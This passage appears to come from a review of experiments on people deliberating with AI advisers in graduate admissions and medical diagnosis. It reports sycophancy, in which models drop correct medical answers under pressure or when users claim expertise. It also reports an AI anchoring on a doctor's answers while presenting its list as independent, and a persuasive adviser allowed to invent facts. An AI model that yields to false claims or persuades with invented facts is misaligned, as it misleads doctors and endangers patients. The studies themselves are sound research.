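A simple prediction model, trained on simulated applicant profiles, produces the AI's ratings as SHAP values, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, an early language model, handles the conversation. If the user types that a grade average of 3.16 isn't bad, GPT-3.5 identifies the factor and the kind of claim, and ordinary software looks up how 3.16 compares with other applicants' averages. GPT-3.5 then receives this comparison, along with the prediction model's rating and decision, and has to write a reply consistent with all three.

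This keeps the language model from making its own assessment of the applicant, although it can still misstate a figure. The software also finds its statistics after the prediction model has given its rating, so the patterns in its replies may not match what produced the rating, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

A formula decides how far the AI moves towards the user:

AI's new rating = [(1 − U)·(AI's old rating) + S·(user's rating)] / (1 − U + S)

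U is the AI's uncertainty and S is the strength of the user's argument, both between 0 and 1. GPT-3.5 sets S by scoring the argument on nine criteria, including clarity, evidence and logic. In the example above, if U is 0.2, the AI's rating for grades falls from +13 to +4 when S is 0.8, but only to +9.4 when S is 0.2.

The result is a weighted average, so it has the same weakness as naive advice weighting. A user who knows that the applicant's university marks very strictly may be entirely right about the grades, but the AI will usually move its rating only part of the way towards the user's. S also depends on how well the user argues, so a fluent false argument can change the rating more than a clumsy true one. Of the 48 people who tried the system, 11 thought the AI changed its ratings too readily and 13 were unsure why or how it changed them.

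### A test with a weak AI

Ma and colleagues tested the system with 153 people who had been admitted to a graduate programme. Each person judged four applicants. Forty-eight people deliberated with the AI, 51 made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction with its factor weights and then decided, and 54 worked without AI. The prediction model was normally right 80% of the time, but the researchers chose applicants who were hard for both people and the AI to judge, and the model was right half the time on these.

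| | AI with factor weights | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Followed wrong advice | 65% | 47% |
| Rejected right advice | 29% | 32% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 51% | 23% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 5.52 | 4.47 |
| Median time per decision | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one in rejecting right advice. People without AI scored between the two groups and did not differ significantly from either. The researchers did not test whether the accuracy gain would persist with a better AI.

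When an AI is right half the time, relying on it less is itself an advantage. People who deliberated typically moved less than a tenth of the way from their first estimate towards the AI's, while people who saw factor weights moved about halfway. The discussion may simply have protected those who deliberated from bad advice by making them stick to their own judgement.

There is some evidence that it did more than make people generally reluctant to follow the AI. Such reluctance should have reduced agreement with right and wrong advice alike, but agreement fell by 18 points when the advice was wrong and by only 3 when it was right. However, everyone judged the same four applicants, two with right advice and two with wrong advice. If the two with right advice were also easier to judge unaided, people who ignored the AI completely could have produced the same pattern.

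If people behaved the same way at the AI's normal accuracy of 80%, those who deliberated would be right about 65% of the time and those who saw factor weights about 64%. Both groups would do much better by always following the AI. Deliberation therefore suits cases where the AI is less accurate, if someone can identify them beforehand.

Deliberation helped some people notice an unfair pattern. The prediction model added 11 points for applicants from the United States and subtracted 4 for those from Asia. Of the 48 people who deliberated, 15 questioned this or something similar. People who saw factor weights were shown the same figures but had no conversation in which to object.

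The effort may be hard to sustain. In an earlier trial run with eight or ten applicants, people stopped discussing conflicts after three or four and just moved the sliders.

### Doctors and AI assess the same patient

The best-known medical test of a similar idea used a much stronger AI. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) asked 70 American physicians to work through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group had written them.

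The AI was a version of GPT-4 with detailed instructions for working with a doctor. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the system and read its analysis before writing their own answers. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites, then pasted in both the case and their answers. After reading the AI's analysis, they revised or kept their answers.

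The system could then combine the two analyses in a table. For each diagnosis, the table showed whether the doctor, the AI or both had proposed it, with a short critique of the evidence. The table appeared automatically in the AI-second group and was optional in the AI-first group. Doctors in both groups could discuss any point with the AI afterwards.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
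| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups clearly improved on conventional resources, by 9.9 points with the AI first (plausible range 4.7 to 15) and by 6.8 with the AI second (4.0 to 9.6). Neither group's score differed significantly from that of the AI alone, so there is no sign that the physicians and the AI together did better than the AI by itself. The AI's score comes from only 30 sets of answers, and the paper's abstract gives it as 90%, close to the median of 89.5%.

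Some answers got worse. Everett and colleagues scored the final diagnosis and next steps separately, since a doctor would act on these. In the AI-second group, this score rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8% of the group's cases). Eleven of the 12 lost one point out of four, which can be the difference between the best diagnosis and a merely plausible one.

### Drafts as the comparison

The 75% for conventional resources is the average score of the AI-second group's first answers, before they saw the AI's analysis. The rise from 75% to 82% compares the same physicians' first and final answers. Between the two, they received the AI's analysis but also had more time and another look at the case, so some might have corrected mistakes even without an AI. They also knew they could revise, so they may have put less effort into their first answers.

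The comparison for the AI-first group has a related problem, because it sets the group's finished answers against other physicians' drafts. A control group that worked without AI and then spent the same amount of time reviewing its answers would have been a fairer standard for both groups.

The drafts in the newer trial were probably not much worse than finished work. An earlier trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), used the same cases and scoring. Its physicians with only conventional resources had a median score of 74%, and they had no later chance to revise with an AI. The comparison does not show how much a second look would have added.

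Extra time is less likely to explain the AI-first result. That group averaged 631 seconds per case, compared with 688 in the AI-second group and a median of 565 among the earlier trial's physicians without AI. The median isn't strictly comparable, since a few slow cases raise an average more than a median, but the true difference is probably small.

### Access to an ordinary chatbot

Goh and colleagues tested whether physicians do better with ChatGPT. Half of the 50 physicians could use GPT-4 through the ordinary chat window alongside conventional resources. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a plausible range from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, so the physicians gained little from access to a system that could outscore them.

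Everett and colleagues attribute the larger gains in their own trial to its collaborative design, because the AI alone did about equally well in both trials. That makes a better model an unlikely explanation, but there are several other possible explanations.

One possible explanation for the difference is chance. *Augmentation or erosion* points out that the earlier result rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. A rough calculation from the published ranges suggests that the gap between the earlier result's 2-point gain and the AI-second group's 6.8 points could easily be random variation. The gap between 2 points and the AI-first group's 9.9 is borderline.

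The physicians also differed in how often they used such AI systems, with 16% using them at least weekly in the earlier trial and 39% in the later one. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that language models help doctors more when the doctors have been trained in AI or use the models as part of a collaborative procedure.

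Perhaps most importantly, the two groups of physicians probably saw answers of different quality. Goh and colleagues obtained the 92% with a prompt they had refined, while their physicians had to write their own prompts. In the later trial, a member of the research team showed physicians how to paste in the whole case, and the system already had its instructions, so the physicians saw something close to the AI's best answer every time. This alone could have raised their scores, even if the AI had never used their reasoning.

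Simply giving people access to an AI has also worked in another trial. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes how 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five cases, with half of the physicians using GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (plausible range 2.7 to 10.2). That is almost the same gain as in the AI-second group, though this trial used no special procedure for combining views. But physicians with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case, and some of the benefit may have come from the extra thought.

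### Who goes first

Overall scores did not clearly differ between the AI-first and AI-second groups. The AI-first group scored 3 points higher, with a plausible range for the difference from −1.7 to 7.6. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). This was one of several secondary comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated before a hospital bases its choice of procedure on it.

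The difference may have arisen because the AI contributed less when it went second. Its instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but it had already been given those answers along with the case. Everett and colleagues compared 29 of the AI's analyses from each group with the initial diagnoses of physicians in the AI-second group. All three of a physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time when it had been given that physician's answers, and 3% of the time when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

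The sample came from only two of the six cases, and another language model judged which diagnoses matched. Even so, 14 matches against one is hard to attribute to chance. The AI seems to have anchored on the doctor's answers, meaning it started from them and stayed too close. This probably left the doctor with fewer new ideas. The doctor may also mistake the repetition for independent agreement.

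Telling the AI to ignore the doctor's answers did not work, but software could withhold them until the AI had recorded its own analysis. The doctor could also answer before seeing the AI's view, which would reduce the risk of anchoring on it. The dermatology experiments gave modest evidence of that risk.

Other problems may have weakened the AI-second procedure. Six physicians in that group did not always follow the instructions, for instance by pasting in the case without their answers. The AI also left out the combined table in about 10% of that group's cases.

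Conversation does not seem to have been essential. In the AI-second group, 14 of the 43 physicians typed nothing beyond the required material, and all 14 still changed some of their answers. The AI-first group did at least as well, although the AI's initial analysis did not use their reasoning and the combined table was optional. These results suggest that much of the benefit came from reading a good analysis.

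### When the AI gives in

In one case in the trial, the AI described a patient with a recorded temperature of 99.6 °F as having a fever. The physician pointed out that this was below the usual threshold, and the AI corrected itself. Deliberation depends on such corrections, but an AI that changes its answer whenever a user objects will also abandon correct ones. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to side with the user at the expense of accuracy.

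*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) measured how often five freely available models adopted users' false claims in 1.2 million simulated exchanges. When a model had answered a medical question correctly and the user then made a false claim, the model adopted the claim 7.0% of the time. When the false claim came with the original question, the model gave a wrong answer that matched it 2.5% of the time. The two figures measure somewhat different failures, since only the first requires the model to abandon an answer. Ping and colleagues also note that SycEval, a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues, found more sycophancy when the claim came with the question.

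The models yielded more to users who claimed expertise. They gave up correct answers in 9.0% of exchanges with supposed physicians and 5.1% of those with laypeople. After adjustment for differences between questions and models, the odds of giving up a correct answer were 2.62 times as high with physicians. The users' medical claims were false and concerned general knowledge, not findings from examining a patient, where deferring to a doctor would make sense. A doctor may therefore be less likely than a patient to be corrected for the same mistaken belief.

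Users who cited fake expert guidelines when challenging an answer succeeded less often (5.7% of the time) than those who cited nothing (8.7%). The models' written reasoning suggests that they examined the fake sources more closely than objections without sources. Giving a model the verified answer in its instructions reduced the success rate only from 7.8% to 6.3%. The rate varied much more between models, from 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.1% for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

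Repeated pressure can make a model abandon correct answers far more often than a single challenge does. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), simulated users challenged nine models' correct answers three times, with increasing force and no valid new evidence. By the third challenge, GPT-4o had abandoned 16% of its correct answers when the user only asked it to check again, 63% when the user offered a plausible but false medical argument, and 96% when the user posed as a senior doctor. Averaged over all four kinds of pressure tested, GPT-4o kept about 42% of its correct answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 each kept more than 85%.

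These models are no longer the newest, and few doctors would press a false claim three times. But the differences show that a model can answer correctly at first and still change its answer when a user challenges it. GPT-4o had the best initial accuracy of the nine models. An accuracy test alone would therefore be a poor way to choose an AI for deliberation.

Patients can influence an AI in the same way. In an example from *The Patient Is Always Right?*, a 2026 study of nine models, a simulated patient believes in an invented disease, "Vorliera syndrome", and within one turn the model replaces its correct leading diagnosis with it. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* found that six models became much less accurate when simulated patients had biased beliefs. Ordinary dialogue changed their accuracy by no more than 6 points, so the beliefs caused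 most of the decline.

Xiao and colleagues trained models on examples of evidence-based resistance to pressure, which almost stopped them from changing their answers when pressed. They also tested whether models would correct wrong first answers when given valid evidence. Both tests are necessary because a model that never changes its answer would also keep wrong ones, as in the fever example.

### Deliberating with an AI that is wrong

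The opposite danger is that the AI sticks to a wrong answer and persuades the user to accept it. In the admissions experiment, people who deliberated followed wrong advice less often. Jones and colleagues, however, found that conversation could make wrong advice much more convincing. In the experiment where the adviser argued against the right answers students were most confident in, students gave up those answers 42% of the time after a conversation and 17% of the time after a one-line hint.

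Jones and colleagues told their adviser, GPT-4.5, to persuade people and allowed it to invent facts. Ma and colleagues used the much weaker GPT-3.5 and restricted it to the prediction model's statistics, and 15 of their 48 participants complained that it relied too heavily on data over logic. Because an unconvincing AI is easy to resist when it is wrong, the lower over-reliance in the admissions experiment may not carry over to an AI that argues well.

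The user's prior knowledge also matters. In their first conversation, before the adviser had any record, the students discussed questions they felt sure about. Across two experiments, they accepted the AI's opposing answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. This difference disappeared on later questions they felt unsure about. Deliberation may therefore work best for people who can already defend their own answer, though even when they felt sure, the students accepted more than half of the false arguments.

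More discussion can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. In a study by Carro and colleagues, people judged a debate between two AIs and then discussed their verdicts with other judges. In groups of people, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% while confidence rose from 65.8% to 71.1%. In mixed groups of people and AI judges, the people's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance, and their confidence rose by 5 points. A doctor who feels more confident after discussing a case with an AI therefore has little reason to treat that confidence as evidence of being right.

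### Testing what the exchange adds

Neither deliberation experiment isolates the value of exchanging reasons. In the admissions experiment, people who deliberated saw the same predictions as the comparison group, so a better AI can't explain their advantage. But they also rated every factor, received extra statistics and spent seven times as long on each decision. In the medical trial, physicians received a strong AI's analysis, and one group also got a second look at their own answers. Requiring a first answer can change how people use advice, so that requirement also needs to be the same for everyone.

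A clearer experiment would have doctors answer each case alone and then spend another five minutes on it. Researchers would randomly assign them to one of five groups:

| Group | What the doctor does in the extra five minutes |
|---|---|
| Second look | reviews the case without AI |
| Answer | sees the AI's diagnosis |
| Reasons | sees the diagnosis and the AI's reasons |
| Someone else's exchange | also reads the AI's discussion of the case with another doctor |
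| Own exchange | also discusses their own reasons with the AI, and both may revise |

The AI would produce its first answer from the case alone, before the experiment began, so that every doctor received the same advice. Improvement in the second-look group would measure the effect of extra time and rereading. The gap between that group and the answer group would measure the value of the AI's diagnosis, and the gap between the answer group and the next group would measure the value of the AI's reasons. The last two groups would read similar amounts of argument, so a difference between them would come from the AI engaging with the doctor's reasoning.

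Some cases should include a fact that only the doctor receives, such as a physical examination finding, because otherwise the doctor may have nothing to contribute that the AI lacks. Others should include wrong advice from the AI, and the study should report results for right and wrong advice separately. Repeating the experiment with a weaker and a stronger AI would show whether the exchange still helps as the AI improves.

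Such a trial would have to be large. Goh and colleagues had 25 physicians in each group and could measure the difference only to within about 6 points either way. With the same precision per physician, detecting a 3-point benefit with 80% probability would take about 200 physicians in each group, or 1,000 in all. Detecting a 6-point benefit would take about 50 in each. Measuring the effect only in cases where the AI's advice is wrong would take more physicians, since each would see only a few such cases.
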